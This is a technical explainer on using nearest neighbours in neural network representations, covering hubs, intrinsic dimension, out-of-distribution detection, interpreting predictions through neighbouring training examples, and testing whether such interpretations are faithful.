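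Clusters also help keep distances meaningful in many dimensions. Suppose the data form ten equally large clusters, with distances of about 1 between points in the same cluster and about 3 between points in different ones. About a tenth of all distances are then near 1 and the rest near 3, so the mean is 2.8 and the standard deviation is 0.6. The relative spread is 21%, however many dimensions there are. Training a network to classify pushes its representations towards this arrangement, especially in the last layers.

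Bennett, Fayyad and Geiger, in *Efficient Approximation of Nearest-Neighbor Queries over Large Databases*, also objected that the arguments against using nearest neighbours in high dimensions rest on assumptions that are too restrictive. The two groups disagree less than this objection suggests, since Beyer and colleagues say that their theorem does not make such neighbours meaningless in general.

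Inside a tight cluster, distances can concentrate again, so the single nearest example may be an arbitrary member of the right group. Beyer and colleagues recommend returning the whole cluster in that case. They also warn that clustering helps only if the query falls inside a cluster. For a query outside all of them, the choice of nearest cluster can be as arbitrary as that of the nearest point in the cube. An out-of-distribution input may well be such a query, and then its neighbours' labels mean little, but their distances can still be informative. In the example, an input at a distance of 3 from everything stands out because ordinary inputs have neighbours at a distance of 1.

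### Intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a dataset is the number of coordinates needed to describe it locally, which can be smaller than the number the representation uses. Points along a bent wire in a room have three coordinates each, but one number, the distance along the wire, is enough to locate them. More formally, if the share of the data within a small radius r of a point grows in proportion to r^m, the intrinsic dimension at that point is m.

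This definition leads to a way of estimating m from neighbour distances. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, give the usual maximum-likelihood formula, in which T_i is the distance from a point x to its i-th nearest neighbour:

m̂(x) = [ (1/(k−1)) Σ_{i=1}^{k−1} log(T_k / T_i) ]⁻¹

If the three nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 1.5 and 2, the estimate is 2.0. If they are at 10, 10.5 and 11, it is 14.1, because neighbours at almost equal distances produce a high estimate. The final figure is an average over many points. A popular variant called TwoNN uses only the two nearest neighbours of each point.

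Estimates of intrinsic dimension for trained networks are usually far below the number of coordinates. *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations* (Gong, Boddeti and Jain, 2018) reports estimates of 16 dimensions for a face-recognition network and 19 for a ResNet image classifier, both with 512-number representations. Compressing the ResNet representation to 19 numbers reduced accuracy on a 100-class version of ImageNet from 83.4% to 77.0%, so those numbers kept most, but not all, of the useful information.

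*Statistics of Visual Responses to Object Stimuli from Primate AIT Neurons* (2016) reports estimates of 159, 62 and 50 for three successive layers of VGG, an older image network. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Gong and colleagues because the method is based on principal component analysis, which finds the straight-line directions in which data vary most.

Estimates of dimensionality commonly fall in the later layers, but they often rise in the early ones. *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found this pattern in two networks, trained on pictures of clothing and on CIFAR-10. Passing data through ReLUs raised the estimate by 16% on average.

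Schulte and Rügamer prove that the true intrinsic dimension cannot rise between layers like this. Nearly all standard network layers can stretch distances only by a limited factor, so they cannot raise the dimension of the data, just as stretching and folding a sheet cannot turn it into a solid block. The rising estimates must therefore be wrong, even for comparing layers. They also tested the estimators on data of known dimension and found that they underestimated it, with an error that grew drastically as the true dimension rose.

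*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) attributes such rises to estimating dimension from a finite set of points. Stretching a surface far enough in one direction makes the sampled points look like a line, so the estimate drops to one. A layer that reversed the stretching would then raise the estimate, even though the surface's actual dimension had not changed.

Schulte and Rügamer suggest reading the estimates as an indication of how evenly the variance is spread over different directions. In three language models, each with around seven or eight billion weights, they found that the estimates closely followed a measure of this evenness. Through the early layers, the distances to near and more distant neighbours grew by similar amounts, so the ratios between these distances moved towards 1 and the estimates rose.

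This is less of a setback for using neighbours than it sounds. Strictly speaking, the intrinsic dimension of a language model's representations is zero, because a finite vocabulary can produce only separate points. But a low true dimension doesn't guarantee useful neighbours. Beyer and colleagues give a similar example in which the corners of a high-dimensional cube form a set of dimension zero, yet random corners have even worse contrast than uniform points. The estimated dimension is more relevant because it is computed from the distance ratios that determine whether the nearest neighbour stands out.

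### Whether a different norm helps

Euclidean distance is one of a family of measures called L_p norms:

L_p(a, b) = (|a₁ − b₁|^p + |a₂ − b₂|^p + …)^(1/p)

With p = 2 this is Euclidean distance, and with p = 1 it is Manhattan distance, the sum of the differences. A larger p gives more weight to the coordinates in which two points differ most.

Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim (2001), in *On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Space*, studied how the choice of p affects relative contrast, which is (D_max − D_min)/D_min. For two uniform random points measured from a corner of the cube, they proved that the expected contrast is approximately

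C / √(m(2p + 1))

where C is a constant. Contrast falls with the square root of the dimension whatever the norm, but a smaller p gives a better starting point. By this formula, Manhattan distance in 2,048 dimensions has as much contrast as Euclidean distance in about 1,230.

In simulations with ten random points, Manhattan distance had higher contrast than Euclidean distance in 85% of trials in two dimensions and 98.2% of trials in 100 dimensions. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore tried fractional values of p below 1, which raise the contrast further.

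More contrast is useful only if the points that are closer are also more relevant. The researchers tested this on five labelled tabular datasets by counting how many nearest neighbours had the same class as the query. Manhattan distance beat Euclidean distance on all five. The gap was large on the musk molecule dataset (683 matches against 405) and small on the breast cancer dataset (5,196 against 5,052). A p of 0.1 or 0.5 did better still on every dataset, though neither was always best. A norm that uses only the largest coordinate difference did worse than random choice on two of the datasets.

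None of these data came from a neural network. Training shapes the distances in a network's hidden layers, so the ranking could differ there. Manhattan distance is easy to try, but it cannot fix a representation in which distances have already concentrated, because the contrast falls at the same rate for every p as dimensions are added.

### Hubs

Even when distances differ enough to rank the neighbours, the same few training examples may keep turning up as neighbours. We can detect this by listing each training example's k nearest neighbours among the others and counting the number of lists, N_k(x), that contain example x. With n training examples, the counts add up to nk, so their mean is always k. We therefore have to look at how unequal the counts are.

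Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, measured this inequality by the skewness of the counts:

S = E[(N_k − μ)³] / σ³

where μ is the mean of the counts and σ their standard deviation. Skewness is zero for a symmetric distribution and positive when there is a long tail of high counts. For 10,000 uniform random points and k = 5, it was 0.121 in three dimensions, 1.541 in 20 and 5.445 in 100. With normally distributed coordinates it reached 19.210 in 100 dimensions. The points in the tail are the hubs. At the other end are antihubs, which appear in few lists or none.

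Suppose we list the five nearest neighbours of each of 1,000 training examples, which gives 5,000 places in the lists. If ten hubs appear 100 times each, they fill 1,000 places, so 1% of the examples supply a fifth of the labels in the lists. A wrong label on one of these hubs affects 100 lists, while a wrong label on an antihub may affect none. Five neighbours with the same label are also weaker evidence than they seem if two or three of them are hubs that appear in many other lists too.

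Hubs form because some points are a little closer to the centre of the data than others. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026), in *GICDM*, explain this with normally distributed data, for which two random points x and y lie at nearly a right angle as seen from the centre. By Pythagoras,

‖x − y‖² ≈ ‖x‖² + ‖y‖²

In 100 dimensions, a point's squared length is typically 100, so the squared distance between two points is typically 200. A point with a squared length of only 72 is typically at a squared distance of 172 from the others, whatever their direction, so it appears on many of their neighbour lists. In two or three dimensions, direction matters too much for a central position to have this effect.

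Real data usually have several centres. Across 50 datasets, Radovanović and colleagues found that hubs tended to lie close to the centre of their own cluster. The skewness correlated more strongly with the estimated intrinsic dimension (0.80) than with the number of coordinates (0.62). This is another reason to expect a well-clustered representation to cause less trouble than its number of coordinates suggests, though still some.

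Salvy and colleagues looked for hubs in the representations of four image networks and one audio network, using each example's five nearest neighbours (k = 5). Without hubs, the most frequent 1% of examples would appear in neighbour lists slightly more than twice as often as average, and fewer than 1% of examples would never appear. Some of their results are below.

| Network | Coordinates | Dataset | Frequency of the top 1%, relative to average | Examples that never appear |
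|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 4,096 | Photographs of bedrooms | 16.6 | 31% |
| InceptionV3 | 2,048 | CIFAR-10 | 9.0 | 22% |
| DINOv2 | 1,024 | ImageNet | 4.4 | 10% |
| DINOv3 | 4,096 | ImageNet | 8.0 | 20% |
| CLAP (audio) | 1,024 | Music recordings | 4.9 | 9% |

The first column of results can be read as a share of the labels. For VGG16, 1% of the bedroom photographs filled 16.6% of all places. DINOv3, released in 2025, had more pronounced hubs than its predecessor on every dataset tested, so the problem persists in newer networks.

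Hubs also occur in systems that match images to text. Using representations from CLIP, a widely used image–text model, *NeighborRetr* (2025) found 937 items that appeared in fewer than four neighbour lists. A training method designed to balance the lists reduced this number to 121 and improved retrieval.

However, a hub is not always an error. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) finds that the hubs among a language model's predictions are frequent tokens, which a good model should predict often. Similarly, a training example that is typical of its class may belong in many nearest-neighbour lists.

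Salvy and colleagues found that scaling all representations to unit length, which removes differences in length, reduced hubs but did not eliminate them. Averaged over their 17 combinations of network and dataset, the relative frequency of the top 1% fell from 8.8 to 6.0, and the share of examples that never appeared fell from 20% to 12%. Hubs still form unless the points are spread evenly over the sphere, because neighbours tend to lie towards the denser side.

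Rescaling distances by local density works better. One method divides the distance between examples i and j by √(μᵢμⱼ), where μᵢ is the average distance from i to its nearest neighbours. A hub in a dense region has a small μ, so its distances to others increase. Repeating the step until all the local averages were equal reduced how often the top 1% of examples were listed as neighbours to 1.7 times the average, and almost every example appeared in at least one list.

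This correction suits reading labels but needs care when used to detect unfamiliar inputs. An input far from all the training data has a large μ itself, and dividing by that μ removes the distance that should have shown the input was unfamiliar. Applying only the training examples' corrections avoids this, but the corrected distances must then be checked on ordinary held-out inputs.

### Training a network to use fewer features

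Features irrelevant to the classes add to the distance between inputs without helping to tell the classes apart. Ghosal and colleagues tried to reduce the influence of these features with a method they call subspace nearest neighbour (SNN).

An ordinary network computes a class's logit by multiplying each last-layer feature by its weight and adding up all the products, while SNN adds up only the s largest. If the products are 3, 1, 0.5 and −2, the ordinary sum is 2.5, while SNN with s = 2 gives 4. SNN selects the products separately for each input and class, so a tail might count towards "dog" and a screen towards both "laptop" and "television". The network trains with the usual loss on these shortened sums. After training, the detector scores each new input by the distance to its k-th nearest training example.

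The theoretical case for the method concerns density, meaning how thickly in-distribution data fill a region. Neighbour distances provide an estimate of it, because a short distance to the k-th neighbour implies that many examples are packed into a small volume. Let Δ(m) be the true difference in average density between a region where ordinary data are common and one where they are rare, and let Δ̂(m) be the same difference as estimated from neighbours. With N training examples, Ghosal and colleagues prove that

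Δ̂(m) ≥ Δ(m) − O((k/N)^(1/m) + k^(−1/2))

The O means "at most a constant times". For N = 50,000 and k = 50, the first part of the error term is 0.03 when m = 2, 0.50 when m = 10 and 0.997 when m = 2,048. The second part is 0.14 in all three cases. More data would hardly help in 2,048 dimensions, because a hundred times as many examples would only reduce the first part to 0.994.

The theorem gives a lower bound on the estimated difference, and a growing error term only weakens that bound. Once the right-hand side falls below zero, the inequality shows only that the difference is greater than some negative number, which is compatible with excellent detection or none. The theorem therefore does not establish Ghosal and colleagues' conclusion that the estimated difference is likely to vanish in many dimensions if the true difference stays about the same.

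Detection can work even when contrast is poor. Suppose the training data have 2,048 independent, normally distributed coordinates with a standard deviation of 1. Distances from an ordinary input to the training examples average about 64, and they are so similar that the nearest neighbour is nearly arbitrary. But the average varies by only about 0.5 from one ordinary input to the next. An unfamiliar input whose coordinates have a standard deviation of 1.1 has an average distance of about 67.3, which is easy to spot. Detection works here because it compares average distances across inputs, whereas the theorem of Beyer and colleagues is about the distances from a single input.

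By the same arithmetic, if the unfamiliar input's coordinates have a standard deviation of 0.9, its average distance is about 60.9, so it wrongly appears closer to the training data than ordinary inputs do. Salvy and colleagues found a similar effect with points on separate high-dimensional spheres. Points from outside the real data were closer to the real points than the real points were to each other, and standard measures of overlap wrongly rated the two sets as overlapping.

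The experiments are better evidence for SNN than the theorem is. Ghosal and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100, used six other image sets as OOD inputs, and compared SNN with neighbour distances in a normally trained network of the same design. SNN lowered FPR95 from 47.21% to 31.25% and raised AUROC from 0.853 to 0.908, while classification accuracy stayed at about 75%. The improvement was smaller for near-OOD inputs. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 were tested on CIFAR-100 images, SNN lowered FPR95 from 58.34% to 50.10%. A simple score computed from the logits of a normally trained network did almost as well, at 50.64%.

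It is less clear that a lower dimension explains the gain. The best setting kept a quarter of the 342 features for each class, but the distance calculation still used the whole feature vector, so the dimension m did not change. Training may have reduced the number of features that matter in practice, but the theorem does not cover that kind of reduction.

The choice of features also made a big difference. On CIFAR-100, keeping a random quarter gave an FPR95 of 42.21%, and keeping the least relevant quarter gave 63.96%, much worse than using all of them. Keeping only 5% of the features also hurt performance, perhaps because such a small set loses information needed to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

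### Checks to run on one's own data

A few measurements on the chosen layer, with the chosen similarity measure, can show whether any of these problems is serious. A useful comparison for all of them is a shuffled copy of the training representations, in which the values of each coordinate are separately reassigned at random among the examples. Each coordinate keeps its own distribution, but shuffling removes the relations between coordinates, along with the clusters and most of the low-dimensional structure. Radovanović and colleagues used this procedure in their study of hubs and found that it considerably increased the skewness for most high-dimensional datasets.

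One check measures the contrast between near and far examples. For each of several hundred held-out inputs, it divides the median distance to all training examples by the distance to the k-th neighbour. A ratio close to 1 means that the k-th neighbour is barely closer than a typical training example. For 50,000 uniform points in 2,048 dimensions and k = 50, the ratio would be about 1.04. Beyer and colleagues ran a check of this kind on some 13,500 images, each described by 64 numbers representing its colours. For half of the queries, the ratio was below 3 at the tenth neighbour, and they left open whether such neighbours were good enough. No cut-off is right for every task, but a ratio no higher than that of the shuffled copy is a strong reason to try another layer.

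One check is to count how often each training example appears in the neighbour lists of the others, then calculate the skewness of those counts, the share of list places taken by the top 1% of examples, and the share of examples that never appear. The training examples make better queries than a small held-out set. With 1,000 queries, 50,000 training examples and k = 50, the average count is only 1, so many examples would be missing by chance alone. The most frequent hubs are also worth inspecting individually. Some will be typical members of their class, but others may be mislabelled, blank or corrupted, and removing those can improve many lists at once.

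**Estimated intrinsic dimension.** Computing the maximum-likelihood estimate with several values of k, for example 5, 20 and 100, and on random subsets of different sizes shows how stable it is. Exact duplicates have to be removed first, because a neighbour at distance zero makes the estimate at that point zero. An estimate of 15 for a layer with 2,048 coordinates suggests that the uniform-cube figures are far too pessimistic for that layer, though the true dimension may be higher. If the estimate changes a lot with k or subset size, it reflects the sample as much as the layer, and comparisons between layers should use the same examples and k.

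## Reading which inputs a model groups together, and testing the reading

If distances at a layer carry information, the features that neighbouring inputs share can suggest a hypothesis about the model, for example that it recognises dogs partly by the grass they stand on. Such hypotheses are easy to form from lists of neighbours, but confirming one requires changing the input or the training data and checking whether the prediction changes too.

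### Like and unlike neighbours

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025) retrieve two lists of training examples for an input, measuring distance at the last hidden layer. The nearest like neighbours are the k closest examples of the class that the model predicted. The nearest unlike neighbours are the k closest examples from each of the other classes, sorted by distance.

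An ordinary search often returns ten examples of one class, which leaves nothing to compare them with. Searching only the predicted class has a worse flaw, because every result carries the predicted label even if none of them looks like the input. Stoica and colleagues trained a small network on the handwritten digits 0 to 5 and showed it an 8, which it classified as a 3. The nearest 3s did not look much like the 8, which was closer to the training 2s than to the 3s. Someone who saw only the 3s might have accepted the label.

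The network can output 3 when the 2s are closer because it compares weighted sums of features, and these need not follow distance.

Unlike neighbours also give a rough idea of where the decision boundary is. Suppose we draw a straight line, at the last hidden layer, from the input x to a training example u that the model assigns to another class. The predicted class has to change somewhere on that line, so the boundary is no farther from x than u is. Let g be the logit of x's predicted class minus the logit of u's. Because g changes linearly along the line, it reaches zero at the fraction

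t = g(x) / (g(x) − g(u))

of the way from x to u. If g is 1 at the input and −3 at the neighbour, the two classes tie a quarter of the way along. A third class may take over earlier, in which case the boundary is closer still. This argument depends on the class that the model predicts for u. A mislabelled training example can carry a different label from x and still lie on the same side of the boundary.

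### Looking for a feature that the label leaves out

The like neighbours all have the same label, so the other features they share matter. These might be a background, a camera angle, a pose or, in text, a particular word.

A feature that the neighbours share is informative only if it is more common among them than in the class as a whole. Suppose nine of ten neighbours have a green background. If 85% of the training images in that class do too, ten images picked at random would include at least nine with green backgrounds 54% of the time. If only 30% do, this would happen about once in 7,000 tries. Counting the feature in 50 or 100 random images from the class is usually enough to tell these cases apart.

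This calculation assumes that we chose the feature in advance. In practice people look at the neighbours first and then pick out a feature, and ten photographs have so many properties in common that one will nearly always stand out. A fairer check is to choose the feature using one group of inputs and then count how often it appears among the neighbours of another group.

### Ten basketball players and an American football

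The best-known reading of this kind concerns a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football in a stadium. Stock and Cissé had used the photograph in a study of bias in image models, and a ResNet trained on ImageNet classifies it as basketball. Papernot and McDaniel used the last hidden layer to retrieve the ten nearest training images from the basketball class. Seven showed black players and three showed white players. The basketball in these images was similar in colour to the football and was often in the air near the top of the picture, so Papernot and McDaniel guessed that the football had contributed to the prediction.

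They then cropped the football out of the photograph, and the prediction changed to racket. The ten nearest images in that class all showed white tennis players against a green background. The players were dressed in white and had a hand in the air, much like Obama in the photograph.

The crop is much stronger evidence than the neighbours that the ball mattered. Papernot and McDaniel searched only the predicted class, so the first list would have contained only basketball images whatever had caused the prediction. Most photographs of basketball presumably contain a ball, so the neighbours fit an explanation based on skin colour, clothing or pose about equally well. Only the crop showed that removing the ball was enough to change the predicted class.

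The crop does not rule out an effect of skin colour, and Papernot and McDaniel say the two explanations may be complementary. Seven black players out of ten could reflect an association the model learned, or just the make-up of the training class. Testing the effect of skin colour would require changing it while leaving the ball in place. The crop also slightly changes how Obama is framed, so painting over only the ball would have been a cleaner test.

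### Patterns in text

Two groups applied similar methods to natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses in SNLI, a standard dataset for this task, and some of their habits reveal the label. For example, the word "sleeping" often appears in hypotheses that contradict the premise.

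In *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) used neighbours to measure how much each word matters. They found the 75 nearest training examples at each of several layers and calculated the share that belonged to the predicted class. Then they deleted one word at a time and recorded how far that share fell. On film reviews averaging 20 words, this method highlighted 3.65 words per review, compared with 5.79 when they measured the change in softmax confidence instead.

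The neighbour-based scores were also less likely to give a word the wrong sentiment for its context. The softmax method scored "terribly" as negative even in "terribly charismatic". Wallace and colleagues made 66 positive test sentences with phrases such as "terribly impressive" and ranked the words in each from most negative to most positive. "Terribly" had an average rank of 1.68 with softmax confidence and 7.9 with neighbours.

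In SNLI, the neighbour-based scores gave high importance to many known giveaway words. The word "cat", a giveaway for contradiction, had an average importance rank of 1.42, compared with 3.62 for the softmax method. "Nobody" ranked first every time it appeared in a contradiction. However, the method can miss important words when a text repeats itself. If a review expresses the same opinion in four ways, deleting one of them hardly changes the neighbours, so no word seems to matter.

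Wallace and colleagues found that the retrieved examples made no sense to a human reader, either for film reviews or for SNLI. Two years later, Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, had more success with BERT, a language model pretrained on a large amount of text. Better representations may explain the difference. But Rajani and colleagues present a few selected cases, so it is hard to know how often a list of neighbours is readable.

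In one of these cases, the premise described a man in a white shirt and an orange shirt jumping into the air, and the hypothesis was that his feet were not touching the ground. BERT wrongly predicted a contradiction. The four nearest training examples were all contradictions that mentioned colours, which suggested that the model associated colours with contradiction. Rajani and colleagues checked this with LIME, a tool that alters the input in many small ways and fits a simple model to the changes in the output. LIME ranked the colour words among the most important.

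They then trained BERT on an enlarged dataset that included versions of each example with the smallest edit that reversed its label. The new model classified the jumping man correctly and no longer relied on colours, but it had learned to associate "not" with contradiction. On another example, it wrongly predicted "contradiction" where the original model had correctly predicted "neutral", and three of the example's four nearest neighbours were contradictions with "not" in the hypothesis. LIME again confirmed that the word mattered. On entailments containing a negation, the new model's accuracy was 10% lower than that of the model trained on the original data.

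The hypothesis in the jumping-man example also contains "not". The example's four nearest neighbours all had a negation in the hypothesis, and all were entailments. The word clearly affects which sentences the model groups together, but something else must help decide the label, so "not means contradiction" is still too simple a description of this model.

### Following the vote through the layers

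All these examples use a few layers or just the last. Listing the neighbours' labels at every layer also shows the layer at which the model reaches its final prediction. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, measure this with what they call prediction depth. They take a vote among the 30 nearest training examples at the input, after selected layers and at the softmax output. The prediction depth is the earliest of these points where the vote and all later votes match the network's final prediction.

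Suppose a network classifies a photograph as an airplane. The votes are ship at the input, airplane at layer 1, bird at layer 2, and airplane at layers 3 and 4 and the output. The prediction depth is 3, because every vote from layer 3 onwards is airplane. The airplane vote at layer 1 does not count because the vote at layer 2 differs. If all the votes had been airplane, the depth would be 0. The measure does not use the correct label, so it also works for new inputs.

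Training images with a low depth tended to be clear examples of their class, while those with a high depth tended to be confusing or mislabelled. Average depth rose from pictures of clothing to house numbers, CIFAR-10 and then CIFAR-100, which is the expected order of difficulty. Depths were also similar across random seeds and, to a lesser extent, across types of network.

Prediction depth gives some indication of how stable a prediction is. Baldock and colleagues trained 250 networks, each on a random 90% of the data, and examined each network's predictions for images it had not trained on. When the average depth was low, nearly all the networks predicted the same class. As depth increased, the minimum level of agreement fell linearly. Depth in a single network could be used to predict how much 24 other networks would agree, which takes much less compute than training them all.

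On average, predictions with a low depth were more likely to be correct, but a stable prediction can still be wrong. Some images with a low depth got the same incorrect class from almost every network.

There is also a link to the decision boundary. For an input x with predicted class i, the distance to the boundary in pixel space is approximately

min_{j≠i} |zᵢ − zⱼ| / ‖∇ₓ(zᵢ − zⱼ)‖

where the z's are logits and the denominator measures how quickly the gap between two logits changes as the pixels change. If the gap is 2 and the gradient has a length of 4, the boundary is about 0.5 away. On CIFAR-10, this distance had a correlation of −0.69 with prediction depth, when plotted on a logarithmic scale. Inputs whose neighbours keep changing sides until a late layer therefore tend to be close to the boundary.

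### Four kinds of hard example

An image's prediction depth can differ depending on whether the network trained on that image. Baldock and colleagues compared the two depths and described four extremes, shown here with examples from the bird class in CIFAR-10.

| Depth when held out | Depth when in the training set | Description | Typical birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Easy | Small garden birds |
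| Low | High | Looks like a different class | Birds in flight against a blue sky, which resemble airplanes |
| High | Low | Ambiguous unless the label is given | Ostriches |
| High | High | Ambiguous | Unclear photographs and rare types of bird |

The distinction affects what to do about an error. An image that looks like a different class may have the wrong label, so someone should check the label. If the image shows a rare type of bird, more training examples of that type might help.

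For the third type, the network often has the right answer in its early layers and changes it in later ones. Baldock and colleagues took the 100 images that best fitted this description and replaced the network's prediction with the neighbours' vote at layer 4, which raised accuracy from 25% to 98%.

This figure is less impressive than it looks because the choice of images explains much of it. A network usually fits its training labels, so a low depth in the training set means the neighbours already voted for the correct class in the early layers. Choosing such images nearly guarantees that an early vote will do well. The choice also requires having trained on the image with its label, which is impossible for a new input. The experiment does show that a middle layer can hold correct information that later layers override.

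### Finding wrong labels

Nearest neighbours can also reveal wrong labels in a dataset. Papernot and McDaniel searched two test sets, one of handwritten digits and one of house numbers, for images whose neighbours strongly supported a class other than the recorded label. They found a 4 labelled as a 9 and a 5 labelled as a 1. Other images were ambiguous, such as a digit that the writer had apparently corrected from a 5 to a 0. The same search found no wrong labels in a set of traffic signs. Nobody knows how many wrong labels there were in total, so it is unclear how many the search missed.

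Rajani and colleagues got around this by planting errors. They changed the labels of 10% of 1,666 SNLI training examples and trained BERT on the result. For each held-out example, they compared BERT's prediction with the label of the nearest training example, and flagged that training example if the two differed. This flagged about 145 examples, of which 122 (84%) were wrong, so it found 73% of the 167 planted errors. Checking the examples with the highest training loss, a common alternative, would have required going through about 65% of the training set to find as many.

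Two things made this test easier than most real searches. First, the standard SNLI held-out set contains 9,842 examples, about six for every training example, so most training examples had a fair chance of being the nearest neighbour of some held-out example. With a larger training set, many never would be, especially antihubs. Second, the errors were random, whereas human annotators tend to make mistakes on ambiguous examples, whose neighbours may well have mixed labels too.

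The choice of layer matters when the query is a training example. Baldock and colleagues gave 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images random labels. In the early layers, the neighbours of these images still voted for the original class, but in later layers they voted for the random label, because the network had memorised it. A search for wrong labels that uses last-layer neighbours can therefore miss the ones the network has memorised best.

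### Letting the neighbours vote

In *Improving classifier decision boundaries and interpretability using nearest neighbors*, Schneider and Casanova (2025) argue that networks risk overfitting to the few training examples near their decision boundaries.

Schneider had earlier illustrated how sparse the data are between classes in CIFAR-10. He took the average representation of one class, found the class with the closest average, and projected the images of both classes onto the line between the two averages. Most images clustered around the averages, and the network confused the classes mainly in the middle of the line, where there were few images.

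His method of mixing the neighbours' outputs into the prediction is a weighted average:

final output = w C(x) + (1 − w) (C(x₁) + … + C(x_k)) / k

C(x) is the network's output for the input, x₁ to x_k are the input's neighbours, and w is the weight of the input's own output. By default, w is 0.88 and k is 3. Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and the network gives the neighbours an average probability of 0.9 for A. If it gives the input itself a probability of 0.48 for A, the final probability of A is 0.88 × 0.48 + 0.12 × 0.9 = 0.53, so the prediction changes from B to A. If it gives the input 0.40, the final probability is 0.46 and the prediction stays B. These neighbours can change the prediction from B to A only if the input's own probability of A is above about 0.45.

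The method therefore changes few predictions. For three networks trained on ImageNet, between 98.8% and 99.3% of predictions stayed the same, and the rest were for images whose neighbours were farther away than usual. Accuracy rose by about 0.1 to 3 percentage points. Giving the neighbours 24% of the weight produced the largest gains, raising one network from 50.5% to 53.6% on CIFAR-100 and from 81.6% to 83.1% on CIFAR-10. With the same weight, a second network gained 1 point on CIFAR-100 and 0.2 points on CIFAR-10. Both were small networks that Schneider trained without data augmentation, so they had more room to improve than a carefully tuned model would.

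Instead of averaging, Rajani and colleagues used the neighbours' vote only when the model's softmax confidence was below a threshold set on held-out data. On a difficult inference dataset, accuracy rose from 44.4% to 47.9% for RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and from 47.2% to 48.5% for BERT. On the original SNLI data, accuracy changed by 0.1 points or less.

Overall accuracy can stay the same while accuracy rises on some types of example and falls on others. On a test set designed to catch models that use superficial shortcuts, using nearest neighbours raised BERT's accuracy on one type of non-entailment from 18.2% to 24.6%, and on another from 23.3% to 25.4%. Its overall accuracy stayed at 52.4%, so it must have got a similar number of additional entailments wrong.

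### Testing whether a reading is faithful

A reading is faithful if it describes what the model's prediction depends on. Neighbours can suggest a reading that is convincing but not faithful, so any reading needs checking.

The simplest check is to count how often the neighbours' majority label matches the model's prediction. If they often disagree, the neighbours describe a different classifier. Comparing accuracies is not enough, because two classifiers can be equally accurate and make different mistakes. Wallace and colleagues' SNLI model was 81.2% accurate with its usual softmax and 81.0% accurate when the neighbours decided, so the two methods could have disagreed on anywhere from 0.2% to 37.8% of the examples. Papernot and McDaniel's digit classifier had accuracies of 99.2% and 99.1%, so the two methods could have disagreed on at most 1.7%.

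Agreement is also worth counting separately for the inputs that the model gets wrong, since people most want to explain those. Overall agreement can be 98% even when the neighbours explain few of the errors.

The two classifiers can agree for different reasons. Wallace and colleagues' word scores show which words affect the neighbours' vote, so applying them to the original network assumes that both classifiers respond to the same words. To test this directly, one can edit the feature and check how the network's own output changes, as with the football.

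An edit needs a control, because almost any large change to an input can affect the prediction. If deleting the colour words changes 30% of a model's predictions, we need to compare that with the percentage that change when we delete the same number of other words. The edited input should also look like something that could have appeared in the training data. Covering a ball with a grey rectangle removes the ball but adds a rectangle, which may itself change the prediction. If other edits, such as cropping, blurring and filling in the background, have the same effect, the rectangle is less likely to be the cause.

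The third test is to remove the neighbours from the training set and retrain the model. Rajani and colleagues did a version of this on the 1,666 SNLI examples. They removed the 10% of training examples that appeared most often as neighbours and retrained BERT from the start. Accuracy fell by 4.6%, compared with 1.2% after removing a random 10%. Raising the share to 30% lowered accuracy by a further 6% for the frequent neighbours and 4% for the random examples. These figures are averages over three runs.

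The paper concludes that a model's prediction for a specific example is closely related to that example's neighbours. The experiment supports a weaker claim, that hubs (examples which often appear as neighbours) matter more than average to the model's overall accuracy. It does not test whether removing an input's neighbours changes the prediction for that input.

Such a test requires many retrained models because retraining is noisy. Baldock and colleagues found that predictions with a high depth depend heavily on the random seed and the choice of training data. If 40% of models retrained without random examples change their prediction for an input, a change in one model retrained without the neighbours doesn't show that removing the neighbours caused it. Distinguishing a rate of 40% from one of 60%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, would take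 roughly 95 models retrained without the neighbours and another 95 retrained without random examples. This is feasible for a small classifier but not for a large language model.

### Why resemblance is not influence

A training example can be very similar to an input without affecting its prediction, while a very different example can determine it. Suppose a classifier is trained on seven points on a line, with class A at 0, 5 and 7 and class B at 11, 12, 13 and 28. It puts the boundary halfway between the class averages, which are 4 and 16, so the boundary is at 10.

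An input at 8.5 is labelled A, and its nearest neighbour is the A at 7. If we remove that neighbour, the average of A falls to 2.5 and the boundary moves to 9.25, so the input is still labelled A. If we instead remove the B at 28, the example farthest from the input, the average of B falls to 12 and the boundary moves to 8, so the input is labelled B. The nearest example therefore supports the prediction but isn't necessary for it, and the prediction does depend on an outlier that a list of nearest neighbours would leave out.

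Neural networks are more complicated, but the same thing can happen because every training example helps to set weights that all inputs share. Near-duplicates are another reason. If the training set contains twenty almost identical photographs, removing the closest one changes very little because the other nineteen have almost the same effect on the weights, though removing all twenty might change a lot.

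The representation also comes from training. The network may have learned to place wolves and huskies together from thousands of other images, so the wolves nearest a husky can result from what the network learned without being the images that taught it. This may partly explain why similarity between representations has been a poor predictor of the effects of retraining in language models.

Neighbours directly affect a prediction that is calculated from them, as in Schneider's average, where we can remove a neighbour from the stored examples and recalculate the output exactly without retraining. This measures the neighbour's effect on the average, but not its effect on the network's weights during training. *Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor* (2025) aims to combine a neural network's abilities with the case-based explanations of the nearest-neighbour rule.

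### Whether neighbours help people

Nearest neighbours can explain a model's prediction faithfully and still be of no use to the reader, because they can make a wrong prediction look right. If a model mistakes one species of sparrow for another, the nearest neighbours from the predicted class will be the most similar photographs of the wrong species, chosen from perhaps hundreds. A user who sees only those may well accept the mistake.

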